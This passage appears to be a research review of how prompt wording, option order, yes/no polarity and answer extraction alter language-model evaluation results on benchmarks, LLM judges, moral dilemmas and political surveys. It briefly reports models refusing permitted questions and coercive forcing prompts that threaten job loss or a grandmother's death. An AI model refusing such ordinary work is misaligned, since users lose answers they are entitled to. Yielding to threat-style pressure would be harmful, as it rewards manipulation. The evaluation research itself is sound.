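On GPQA Diamond, at least one template changed whether Gemma 2's answer was right on 24 of the 50 questions. A question counts even if only one of the twelve results differs, so this figure overstates the effect of a typical rewording. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's answers still switched between right and wrong on 7 of the 50 questions, but its average accuracy hardly moved because the gains and losses mostly cancelled.

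For the forced choices, the experiment also switched from probabilities to written replies at the same time as it replaced the scoring rule with a model. A simple program that found the letter in each written reply might have produced much of the same improvement.

Later work supports the view that how answers are extracted matters a great deal, but not the view that scoring written replies is always better. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analyzed 140,000 replies from four instruction-tuned models and found that differences in how often a program could parse the answer accounted for much of the difference in accuracy between formats. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% on a multiple-choice cybersecurity test when the evaluators ranked the answer options by probability and 85.9% when they scored its written answers, as Hua and colleagues would predict.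 The same change lowered Gemma 4's score from 86.6% to 45.7%.

*Brittlebench* (2026) is evidence for the other side. Even with solved examples in the prompt, the mildest prompt changes altered the ranking of models on roughly half the tasks. However, some of the changes are typos, which can make a question harder to read as well as change its form.

### What a model hides when it does the scoring

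Marking answers only as right or wrong misses some changes. If a model picks wrong option B under one template and wrong option C under another, both count as wrong and the model looks consistent. Hua and colleagues also told their scorer to ignore any explanation, so a reply that argued for one option and then gave another as its final answer would get the same mark as a confident one. Their human graders marked ambiguous answers as wrong, which also hides hesitation.

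The scorer was reliable on the forced-choice benchmarks, where its agreement with the human majority, corrected for chance, was at least 0.98 (1 is perfect). On NarrativeQA, where the answers are free text, agreement was 0.67.

The scorer's verdict may also depend on how its instructions are worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts that asked a model which of two responses was better. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7 of 10. Ten questions is a tiny sample, and the prompts differed in more than wording because one added step-by-step instructions.

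### JudgeSense: rewording the scorer's instructions

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind, with 25 models as judges and 880 items. Every task was a forced choice. The models judged whether a statement was factually correct, which of two passages was more relevant to a query, which of two responses was better, and how coherent a summary was on a scale from 1 to 5. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each with a request to answer yes or no.

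Each judge saw each item under one instruction, under the same instruction again, and under a reworded one. The measure is a difference between two rates of agreement:

cost of rewording = agreement between identical prompts − agreement between reworded prompts

(The paper subtracts in the other direction, so its costs are negative.) Llama 3 8B gave the same factuality verdict on 99.8% of items when the prompt was identical and on 88.4% when the wording changed, a cost of 11.4 points. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the figures were 99.2% and 97.6%, a cost of 1.6 points. The averages over judges were:

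| Task | Permitted answers | Average cost of rewording, points |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A or B | 3.4 |
| Preference | A or B | 4.5 |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Coherence, with 4–5 and 1–3 merged | High or low | 7.4 |

Merging the five ratings into two removed more than half of the effect on coherence, because most of the changes were of a single point. Models from one company tend to share training data and methods, so the researchers also ran an analysis that didn't treat them as independent. In that analysis, only the effects on factuality and coherence clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect the researchers considered important in practice.

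Subtracting the noise can make an inconsistent judge look stable. When the team ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on identical coherence prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured effect of rewording also fell, from 20.6 points to 12.4, because there was less agreement to lose. The averages in the table therefore exclude any result where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

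An earlier version of JudgeSense, which the team withdrew, had a scoring artifact of its own. One factuality instruction asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate. A judge that correctly answered "yes, it is accurate" to one prompt and "no, it has no errors" to another was scored as having changed its verdict. The mistake became apparent because the flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, and different models are unlikely to be equally unstable. The current version has no such reversed questions.

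Bellibatlu and colleagues also score strictly, counting an unreadable reply as a changed verdict, which is the sort of rule that Hua and colleagues criticise. But no judge gave more than 0.8% unreadable replies on coherence, and only three of the 25 exceeded 1% on factuality, so nearly all of the changes on these tasks were between valid answers. It is still unclear whether the instructions in each pair call for the same judgment, because no independent rater checked them.

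### Rewording prompts that allow a free reply

In a small experiment from July 2026, researchers made 26 variations of each prompt, from typos and formatting to changes of tone and framing, and gave them to 14 models. The tests covered honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In every test, the models replied freely instead of making a forced choice, and another model scored each reply.

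The results were noisy, partly because each test had only two or three original prompts. More capable models were not clearly more stable, and changes of tone did not have clearly larger effects than typos. On sycophancy, varying the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original prompt did. The pattern was weaker for honesty and persuasion. Using a model as the scorer did not eliminate the variation, but the experiment cannot separate changes in the replies from changes in how the scorer rated them.

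*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found more stability on questions that have no answer key. In one, rain starts to fall on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy dog in a waterproof coat, and the model has to say which it would deal with first. Across 262 reworded prompts, none of four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the living subject first. The model chooses between two options here, but it also explains its choice in its own words. The result also concerns an overall rate, which can stay level while individual answers change in both directions.

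### Judgments with no right answer

The scoring errors that Hua and colleagues found can also affect the thermostat question. An evaluator can find them without an answer key by reading a sample of the written replies and checking whether the recorded letter matches the verdict in each. If a template asks for a full sentence, the evaluator should read the letter at the point where it appears in the sentence.

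Their evidence that models are steady is harder to carry over to concept judgments, because it is mostly about average accuracy. The nearest equivalent for concept judgments is the share of "yes" answers across a set of questions. If a rewording turns ten answers out of 100 from "yes" to "no" and another ten from "no" to "yes", that share stays the same, although a fifth of the answers have changed. The average is therefore of little use to someone who wants to know how a model classifies thermostats in particular.

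JudgeSense is closer to the test we need because it compares verdicts item by item, without using the correct answer. On its two-option tasks, rewording lowered agreement by 3.4 to 5.7 points beyond the judges' own noise. That is far below the 76 points reported in 2023, and bad scoring cannot easily account for the drop on factuality. These figures may still underestimate the effect of rewording on judgments about a disputed concept such as agency. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the prompt that produced less consistent verdicts did so mainly on questions that were already borderline, and a thermostat is a borderline agent on most accounts.

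Two-option answers can also hide a change. If a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 55%, the recorded answer is still "yes".

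## Approve or oppose: yes/no verdicts on moral dilemmas

Asking a model both a question and its opposite can reveal a tendency to say "no" that reordering the options cannot, because the model will tend to say "no" to both. The evaluator has to reverse the question deliberately and score the answers correctly. The rewordings in the previous section were meant to keep the meaning of "yes" the same, so the JudgeSense team removed a reversed question that had been included by mistake.

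### A pull toward "no" that people barely show

In the first of four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct). Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the good of a group, and the other 13 set a moral rule against a better overall outcome. One of those 13 was whether to allow medically assisted suicide, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

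The models had a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate that helps a lot of people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

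In the second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues also found a yes-no bias. In an example from 404 Media, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. One wording asks whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether you stay in the meeting rather than help, so answering "no" to both gives contradictory advice. In the third study, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, the average gap between "yes" and "no" wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

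The two biases are easy to confuse because answering "no" usually also means doing nothing. To separate them, researchers have to independently vary which outcome follows from inaction and which outcome "yes" stands for.

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot version, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases, so they concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use. Centaur was also fine-tuned but lacked strong biases, which suggests that the purpose of the fine-tuning matters. However, the study covered only one model family, and the base model may have lacked strong biases because it answered nearly at random.

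### Three possible causes of one "no"

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, accepted that the models' verdicts shift and asked what the shift consists of. In the question "Do you approve of this? Answer only with yes or no", answering "no" rejects the action, but "no" is also a word that a model may favour for reasons unrelated to the action, and it is the last option listed. Repeating the question therefore cannot show which of these three properties led the model to answer "no".

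Huang used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them taken word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, each pairing a model with a reasoning setting, and sent each of the 1,353,104 prompts as a new, separate request. Only the two Gemini models had a system prompt, a one-line instruction to follow the requested format. Most prompts were forced choices, built from 226 templates. The rest asked for ratings or free-text answers. Several Claude models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

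### Stance and bias from opposite questions

The basic method is to ask about an action using two prompts that differ in one word, "Do you APPROVE" and "Do you OPPOSE". Let p+ be the share of "yes" answers to the first question and p− the share of "no" answers to the second. Both measure how often the model favours the action, so they should be equal if the model treats the questions as opposites.

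A pull toward "no" lowers p+ and raises p−. If it moves both by the same amount, it cancels when we add them. Their average is then the approval rate without the pull, and stretching that average onto a scale from −1 (always against) to +1 (always in favour) gives the stance:

z = 2 × (p+ + p−)/2 − 1 = p+ + p− − 1

Subtracting them removes the stance instead and leaves the bias:

b = p+ − p−

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "approve?" 20% of the time and "no" to "oppose?" 90% of the time. Then z = 0.2 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.1 and b = 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. An evaluator who asked only the first question would conclude that the model rejects the action four times out of five, and one who asked only the second would conclude that it almost never objects. Both answers together show that the model is close to neutral on the action and usually answers "no" to either question.

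We can also read b as the model's average rate of "yes" answers, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. This model answers "yes" to the first question 20% of the time and to the second 10% of the time, an average of 15%. A model that treated the questions as opposites would average 50%, whatever its verdicts. Rescaling the 15% gives 2 × 0.15 − 1 = −0.7 again.

### Separating position from word

To find out how much of the bias comes from the position of "no", Huang also reversed the answer options, so that a prompt ended in "no or yes" instead of "yes or no". A preference for the last option favours "no" in the usual order and "yes" in the reversed one. If we count pulls toward "no" and toward the last option as negative, then:

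b (usual order) = word + position

b (reversed order) = word − position

The word part is therefore half the sum of the two biases, and the position part is half their difference. If the invented model's bias of −0.7 shrinks to −0.3 in the reversed order, the word part is −0.5 and the position part is −0.2.

Huang calls the bias in the usual order the apparent bias, since it is what an evaluator with a single layout would see. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an apparent bias of −0.91. It said "yes" in fewer than one in twenty answers, although a consistent model would have said it in half. The word part was −0.70, which leaves −0.21 for position. (People filling in written surveys tend to favour early options, so the lean toward the last one is not a human habit that the model has picked up.)

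The Sonnet 4.5 figures are based on incomplete data. The main decoder, the program that extracts the answers, could not read 19% of the model's replies to these questions, and only 43% of the planned sets of matched prompts were complete. The missing answers alone are unlikely to explain a bias this large, but they make the second decimal place unreliable.

### Neutral labels and the pull toward a verdict

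The word part still mixes two things. A model may prefer the word "no", or it may prefer to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these by replacing the words with arbitrary labels, for instance by asking for "A" for yes or "B" for no. This gives three features to vary:

- the verb (approve or oppose)
- which letter means yes
- whether the "yes" letter comes first or last

Together they make eight versions of each question. Verdict attachment is a model's tendency to answer yes or no regardless of the moral stance that answer expresses. It equals the average score over the eight versions, where an answer meaning yes scores +1 and one meaning no scores −1. A firm moral stance adds nothing to this average, because it produces "yes" to one verb and "no" to the other. A preference for the letter A or for the first option also cancels out, since each means yes in half the versions.

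The table shows three models without reasoning. The position figures follow from the other two, apart from rounding.

| | Apparent bias | Word part | Position part | Verdict attachment, A/B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5's strong tendency to answer "no" came almost entirely from the answer words. When the options were labelled A and B instead of "yes" and "no", it had hardly any tendency to reject, but it favoured one of the letters by 0.40. (Both of its A/B figures rest on only 11 dilemmas.) Opus 5 also favoured one letter, by 0.32, but showed almost no such preference when the labels were 1 and 2, so models may favour a label even when its meaning is neutral.

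GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, looks almost unbiased on the yes/no questions in either order, but with letters, 71% of its answers were affirmative. Combined with its stance on the same questions, this implies that it said it approved of the action 57% of the time when asked whether it approved, and said it opposed the action 85% of the time when asked whether it opposed. The attachment was nearly the same with 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

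The yes/no questions did not show this. They measure only the sum of the pull toward the word and the pull toward the verdict, and Luna's sum was −0.03. Two opposite pulls might have cancelled, or the letters might have brought out a habit that the words do not. We cannot tell which from the yes/no data, and an evaluator who had balanced both the polarity and the order of the questions would have concluded that Luna was unbiased.

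In the first version of Huang's paper, from July 2026, no frontier model showed verdict attachment, and the whole shift appeared to follow the printed surface. The revised version covers newer models, and some of these do show it. Besides Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 had +0.26 and GPT-5.4 mini had +0.22 without reasoning. Opus 5 had only +0.05, so the effect is not general among newer models.

The size of the attachment also depends on how the question is reversed. Huang repeated the forced-choice tests on three configurations with fully rewritten questions in the style of Cheung and colleagues. In these, the two versions name opposite actions ("do you leave?", "do you stay?"), and the verb no longer switches between "approve" and "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, depending on the labels, and was no longer clearly different from zero. The word part of its yes/no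 bias went from −0.03 to −0.29. Noise is unlikely to explain these changes, because although Luna changed its answer on about 14% of identical prompts sent again days later, its average stance on them moved by only 0.001.

So the +0.42 describes Luna's response to the words "approve" and "oppose", and we should not read it as a general tendency to agree. The two Claude models moved the other way under the full rewrite, where their apparent biases grew stronger, to −0.94 (Haiku 4.5) and −0.96 (Sonnet 4.5).

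### Could "no" to both be an honest answer?

A respondent with no view on a dilemma neither approves nor opposes, so they could truthfully answer "no" to both questions, and the formula would give a bias of −1. This is a serious objection to any measurement of this kind. It would also apply if we asked whether the thermostat is an agent and then whether it is a mere mechanism, since someone might think it is neither.

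Huang replies that the models were not generally neutral, because they nearly always chose one course of action when they could answer freely. Huang also argues that an honestly neutral model should keep giving the negative answer when the letter B stands for it, which Sonnet 4.5 did not do. Finally, if being undecided produced the double "no", both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini should have shown it, because both were close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas. Yet their word parts were −0.70 and −0.03 respectively.

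These replies seem to adequately answer the objection for Sonnet 4.5, although the second relies on those 11 dilemmas. The objection hardly applies to Luna, because neutrality might justify answering "no" to both questions but not "yes" to both.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning often reduced the bias, but models did not always reason when asked to. At the "low" setting, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of calls and Luna produced none on 60.5%. Sonnet 4.6 typically used only seven tokens of its 8,000-token reasoning budget. A study that compares "low reasoning" with "no reasoning" may therefore be comparing two conditions in which the model does little or no reasoning.

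When the models did reason at length, the apparent bias moved toward zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. But at Sonnet 4.6's maximum setting, the position part of the bias went from −0.13 to −0.02, while the word part showed no clear change. Huang collected the maximum-setting data about two weeks after the rest, so a change in the hosted model could have contributed.

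A readout problem like the one described in the previous section also occurred here. Sonnet 4.6 at its maximum setting often put its answer in emphasis marks with the full stop inside them, and the main decoder failed on 2,400 of its 6,912 answers. A looser rule recovered all but one of these and left the direction of the results unchanged.

For the GPT models, apparent bias was a poor measure of reasoning's effect. GPT-5.4 mini's apparent bias was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 at the low setting and +0.11 at the high one. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 without reasoning to +0.32 at the low setting and +0.22 at the high one, while its apparent bias barely changed, staying between −0.07 and −0.09.

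### Ratings as a second measure of stance

If yes/no answers are this unreliable, we need other evidence that the models have a stance to measure. Huang asked them to rate, separately, how acceptable it was to take the action and to take the opposite course. The rating questions came in 24 versions, which combined two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), two scale directions, three wordings and the two courses of action. The graded stance, θ, is the difference between the two ratings, averaged over the versions and rescaled to run from −1 to +1.

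θ varied much less between equivalent versions of a dilemma than between dilemmas. The typical spread between versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while the dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 units. Repeating the same version would not have revealed most of the spread between versions. In the median configuration, noise between repeats made up about a tenth of the variation across versions, and 40% of the repeated rating prompts got the same answer every time.

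This is good evidence that the ordering of dilemmas is stable, but it doesn't establish which side the model takes on every dilemma. On one about a rope ladder, Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning had a θ of +0.04 with a spread of 0.15, so even the sign of its stance was uncertain. The same may well be true for a borderline concept such as the thermostat's agency.

Gemini 3 Flash ranked several dilemmas very differently from the other models. For a dilemma about Rwanda, its θ was +0.99, while the frontier average was −0.67. Huang read a sample of its replies and found that it argued for the action before rating it, and also chose that action in free text. Low response bias does not show whether two models agree, and an unusual stance is not in itself a sign of bad measurement.

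### When a small bias means robustness

Resolved by dilemma, the biases were largest where a model was torn and almost vanished where it had a firm view. Huang described this with a two-parameter curve:

p+ = σ((θ + m)/s)

p− = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The susceptibility m is how far the wording shifts the model along its own moral scale. The decisiveness s sets how sharply the verdict changes as θ passes zero, and a *smaller* s means a more decisive model.

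Suppose a hypothetical model has m = −0.2 and s = 0.2. On a dilemma where it has no preference (θ = 0), p+ is σ(−1) = 0.27 and p− is σ(1) = 0.73, so the bias is −0.46. On one where it strongly favours the action (θ = 0.8), p+ is σ(3) = 0.95 and p− is σ(5) = 0.99, so the bias is only −0.04. The susceptibility is the same in both cases, but in the second both probabilities are close to 1 and can differ only slightly, which is called saturation.

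A small average bias can therefore mean either that a model is robust to the prompt format or that it was too decided for the format to change its answers. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so any susceptibility should have been visible, and its m for the answer word was −0.03. This is the best evidence of robustness in the study, though the 95% interval (−0.12 to +0.09) allows a modest effect. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. The fit gives it a sizeable pull toward the word "no" and a smaller one toward the first option, but its average bias hides both because it was firmly decided on nearly all the other dilemmas. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive, with an s of 0.03, that the data provide little evidence about its m.

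The same problem would arise in a test of a model's concept of agency that used only clear cases, such as people and rocks. The model's answers would stay the same under every wording, but its answer about a borderline case, such as a thermostat, might still depend on a bias toward one answer word.

Huang tested the fit blind by predicting Haiku 4.5's biases on ten new dilemmas before decoding any of its yes/no answers to them. The predicted word part was −0.44 and the observed one −0.49; for position, the figures were −0.37 and −0.32. These predictions were close, but those for individual dilemmas were poor (correlations of 0.20 and 0.39). For position, using the average from the old dilemmas would have been more accurate. The fit explains well why biases shrink on decided cases, but there is little reason yet to trust its predictions.

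### Answers in the model's own words

The remaining check used no answer codes. Huang told the models that they had to decide, asked what they would do, and told them not to reply with yes, no or a letter. Two other models, one Claude and one GPT, then read each reply and recorded which action the original model chose.

Models rarely hedged when given this freedom. Both readers found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. The readers agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had made a choice at all. Swapping the order of the options that the readers saw changed none of 2,257 verdicts. The readers were far steadier than the model judges in the previous section, presumably because reporting what someone decided is easier than rating how good a summary is.

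Free-text choices closely followed the ratings, with a median correlation across dilemmas of 0.87 over the 21 configurations tested. They correlated equally well with z, the stance derived from the balanced yes/no questions. Forced choices can therefore preserve information about a model's stance if the evaluator balances the question forms and uses the sum, but a single yes/no question does not ensure this.

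The three methods agree, but they all used the same story texts, so a bias from how a story was told would appear in all of them. The dilemmas are also familiar and may have been in the models' training data. Because the main analysis used only 18 dilemmas, the confidence intervals are somewhat too narrow. In Huang's simulation, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. The large effects would still be clear with wider intervals, but the small ones might not be. Agreement between methods shows that a model's verdicts are consistent, but not that they are correct.

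### Opposite questions for model judges

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on tasks that models often perform as evaluators: judging whether an answer is truthful, a text is toxic, a sentence is grammatical, or a reply gives usable help with a prohibited goal. The models answered each question in a positive and a negative form, such as "toxic?" and "non-toxic?", after reasoning in writing.

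GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers least often, on an average of 5.7% of the pairs, and Llama 3.2 1B most often, on 66.3%. For some models, the rate varied greatly by task. Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory answers on 4.3% of the grammar questions and 70.9% of the toxicity questions.

Hwang and colleagues also report that Llama models lean toward agreeing and OpenAI's models toward rejecting. These leans are mostly small, around one or two percentage points, and they are measured against the average of the models tested, so a positive figure means only that a model agreed more than average. The lean is also a poor indicator of reliability. Llama 3.2 1B had almost none (+0.19 points) because its contradictions in the two directions roughly offset each other. An evaluator who looked only at b would miss these contradictions, just as one who looked only at letter counts, without the flip rate,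 would miss reversed answers.

### Omission bias or a liking for "no"?

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested the preference for inaction again on a much larger set of 218 scenarios. In one, a driver has hit a deer, and it lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if asked, and the question is whether you will ask. In the second, the friend is about to do it anyway, and the question is whether you will stop them. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, so the researchers count that pair of answers as omission bias.

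The rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B, and in each of three model families the larger model had the lower rate. Llama 3.1 went from 49.1% with 8 billion parameters to 11.0% with 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less steady than its low rate suggests, because it answered "yes" to both questions in another 22.7% of scenarios. The researchers had selected scenarios on which a model playing five moral philosophers gave conflicting answers. This selection raised the average rate to about 30%, from about 17% in random samples of the full pool.

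Huang's work exposes a weakness in this design. In both versions of every scenario, inaction is the "no" answer, so a model that favored the word "no" would get a high omission score even if it had no preference for inaction. Lee and colleagues suggest that the bias may go deeper than prompt wording, but their main measure cannot separate a preference for inaction from a preference for "no". They would need a version in which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

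They also tested four prompts meant to remove the bias. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before applying it, lowered the average rate. The rate rose when the prompt asked for a tentative answer followed by an argument against it, or asked the model to imagine the reversed situation. The researchers suspect that a model that commits to "no" early goes on to justify it. The two prompts that lowered the rate also produced more cases of "yes" to both questions.

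## Political statements: forced answers compared with free ones

After Huang told the models that they had to decide, they took a side in nearly all of their free-text replies to moral dilemmas. Chat models from 2023 and early 2024 often declined to take a side on political statements, and evaluators usually pressed them until they did. The resulting answers may reveal a leaning that the models' polite replies concealed, or they may reflect no leaning.

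### The Political Compass with and without forcing

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives an economic position from left to right and a social position from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and +10. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) objects that the test is not a scientific instrument, but researchers have often used it. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found twelve studies that had used it on language models, and ten of them had a prompt meant to make the model pick an option.

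Röttger and colleagues gave ten chat models the statements and the four options without telling them to choose one. They then tried four increasingly forceful instructions. The first was to answer only with the label, and the second added that the model had to pick one of the four options. The third added "or I will lose my job", and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would die. They counted an answer as valid if it chose exactly one option.

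| Model | Valid answers without forcing | With forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% with every prompt |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Mildest prompt worked best |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Plain instructions worked, threats backfired |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | Plain instructions worked, threats backfired |
| Zephyr 7B | None | Mildest prompt worked best |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | None and 1 of 62 | At least 80.6% |
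| GPT-4, two versions | None | Few or none with any prompt |

The same forcing prompt can make one model answer and another refuse. A comparison based only on valid answers would have left out GPT-4 almost entirely.

The researchers also read 100 of the invalid replies from the unforced condition. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. But it refused to discuss the statement in only 6, while it gave arguments for both sides in 63 and argued for one side in 22. The test's scoring discards those 22 replies, even though they are evidence of a possible leaning.

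### Rewording the question and removing the options

In their next experiment, Röttger and colleagues used a forcing prompt that worked on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B v0.1, and worded the opening question in ten ways. When they asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" the statements, it scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one. When they asked it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4, which is further left and more libertarian. This difference is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020.

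Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings, but their answers to individual statements were much less stable. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

The team then removed the answer options and asked the two models to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each statement. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

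Röttger and colleagues describe the result as a shift toward more right-leaning and libertarian answers. But every switch went from "agree" to "disagree", so a response bias could explain much of it. The models may have agreed too often in one format or disagreed too often in the other. On a test with unequal numbers of libertarian and authoritarian statements, such a bias also moves the political score. Their review mentions an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 looked considerably more centrist when the statements were negated, as we would expect if it tended to agree with any statement. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses open text alongside multiple choice partly because of this risk.

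Even the prompts for free-text replies told the models to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing, so the experiment compares forcing a model to choose a label with forcing it to argue a position. In free text, GPT-3.5 still took opposite sides under different wordings on 13 statements, and Mistral did so on 10.

### Survey answers after randomising the order

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) examines whether forced answers contain any opinion at all. The researchers used 25 questions from a US census survey about the respondent's own circumstances, such as sex, health insurance and income. They gave these to 43 base and instruction-tuned models in a plain quiz format, read the probabilities of the answer letters, and averaged each answer's probability over different orders of the options.

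To describe how evenly a model spread its probability, they used normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log k

Here p_i is the average probability of answer i, and k is the number of answers. H is 0 if one answer gets all the probability and 1 if all answers get the same share. A model that always picks A has H = 1, because each answer is assigned to A equally often.

Before the averaging, all models favoured option A, the smaller ones most strongly. After it, base models of every size split their answers almost evenly on practically every question (an H of about 1), whereas the US population divides evenly on some questions and hardly at all on others. The tuned models varied more from question to question, but this did not make them much more like people. Even GPT-4, which came closest to the census figures, gave answers nearer to an even split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

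Random answers affect studies of which social group a model "represents". Suppose moderates split 50/50 on a question and older people split 80/20. A model that answers at random will look more like the moderates than the older people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too: models appeared most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread.

A model with a high H can still have a stance, though. In the earlier thermostat example, "Yes" got 70% in one order and 40% in the other. The average, 55%, gives an H of 0.99, but a slight preference for "Yes" remains. For someone who wants to know which answer a model favours, it matters whether that preference recurs when the question is reworded.

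### A recorded letter and a written refusal

The letter probabilities that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used can disagree with written answers like those that Röttger and colleagues read. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two on 414 questions from US opinion polls. Llama 2 7B's most probable letter differed from its written answer up to 66.2% of the time. The larger Llama 2 models had fewer mismatches, with a rate as low as 13.3% for the 70B version.

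Many of the mismatches were refusals. Llama 2 7B refused to answer up to about half of the questions. "Refused" was one of the lettered options, but a model may instead refuse in prose, and the first-token readout can then record the refusal as an opinion. Stricter instructions generally reduced the mismatches but did not eliminate them.

Written answers also changed less when the options were in a different order. Part of this stability may be repeated refusal, since a model that refuses every time counts as consistent. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, used knowledge questions, where refusals should matter less. Written answers had less letter bias than even PriDe-corrected first-token answers when the two readouts disagreed on more than half the questions. They had no such advantage for a Mistral model with only 10.2% disagreement.

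### Eight ways to get a closed answer

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of the many techniques for getting survey answers from a model, using ten open models, four surveys of political attitudes and 32 million responses. The models had to predict how a described person had answered, so their predictions could be checked against the real person's answers.

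The restricted choice technique allows only the permitted answers, so the model cannot refuse. Another technique lets the model write freely and then has the same model classify its reply. The table shows how well each technique's answers agreed when the researchers reversed the order of the options or replaced their full text with letters (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

| Technique | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion |
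|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Probabilities after "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free reply, then classification | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Restricted choice also predicted individual people's answers better than first-token probabilities did on three of the four surveys. Having the model write out its reasoning first did not consistently help. Ahnert and colleagues therefore advise against using token probabilities and suggest trying restricted techniques first.

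That is good advice for predicting other people's answers, but it doesn't directly apply to a model's own stance. A person in the survey did vote for someone, so there is an answer the model should name. There may be no such answer to "Is a thermostat an agent?", but restricted choice would still produce one, perhaps very consistently.

### Abstention that forcing removes

*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) studied how a model's leanings change when it can abstain. Its subject was social stereotypes, but the problem is the same. One of its benchmarks, BBQ, includes questions that can't be answered from the text and offers "unknown" as an option. Another, UnQover, also asks unanswerable questions but offers only two answers, both naming someone.

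Instruction tuning made models choose "unknown" far more often. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B, it replaced more than half of the base model's stereotypical or anti-stereotypical answers with "unknown". Stereotypical preferences reappeared on UnQover, which offers only two options, especially in small models. GPT-4o mini often abstained on BBQ, which offers "unknown", but favoured female answers on UnQover. The internal activations of base and tuned models remained very similar, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly adds abstention.

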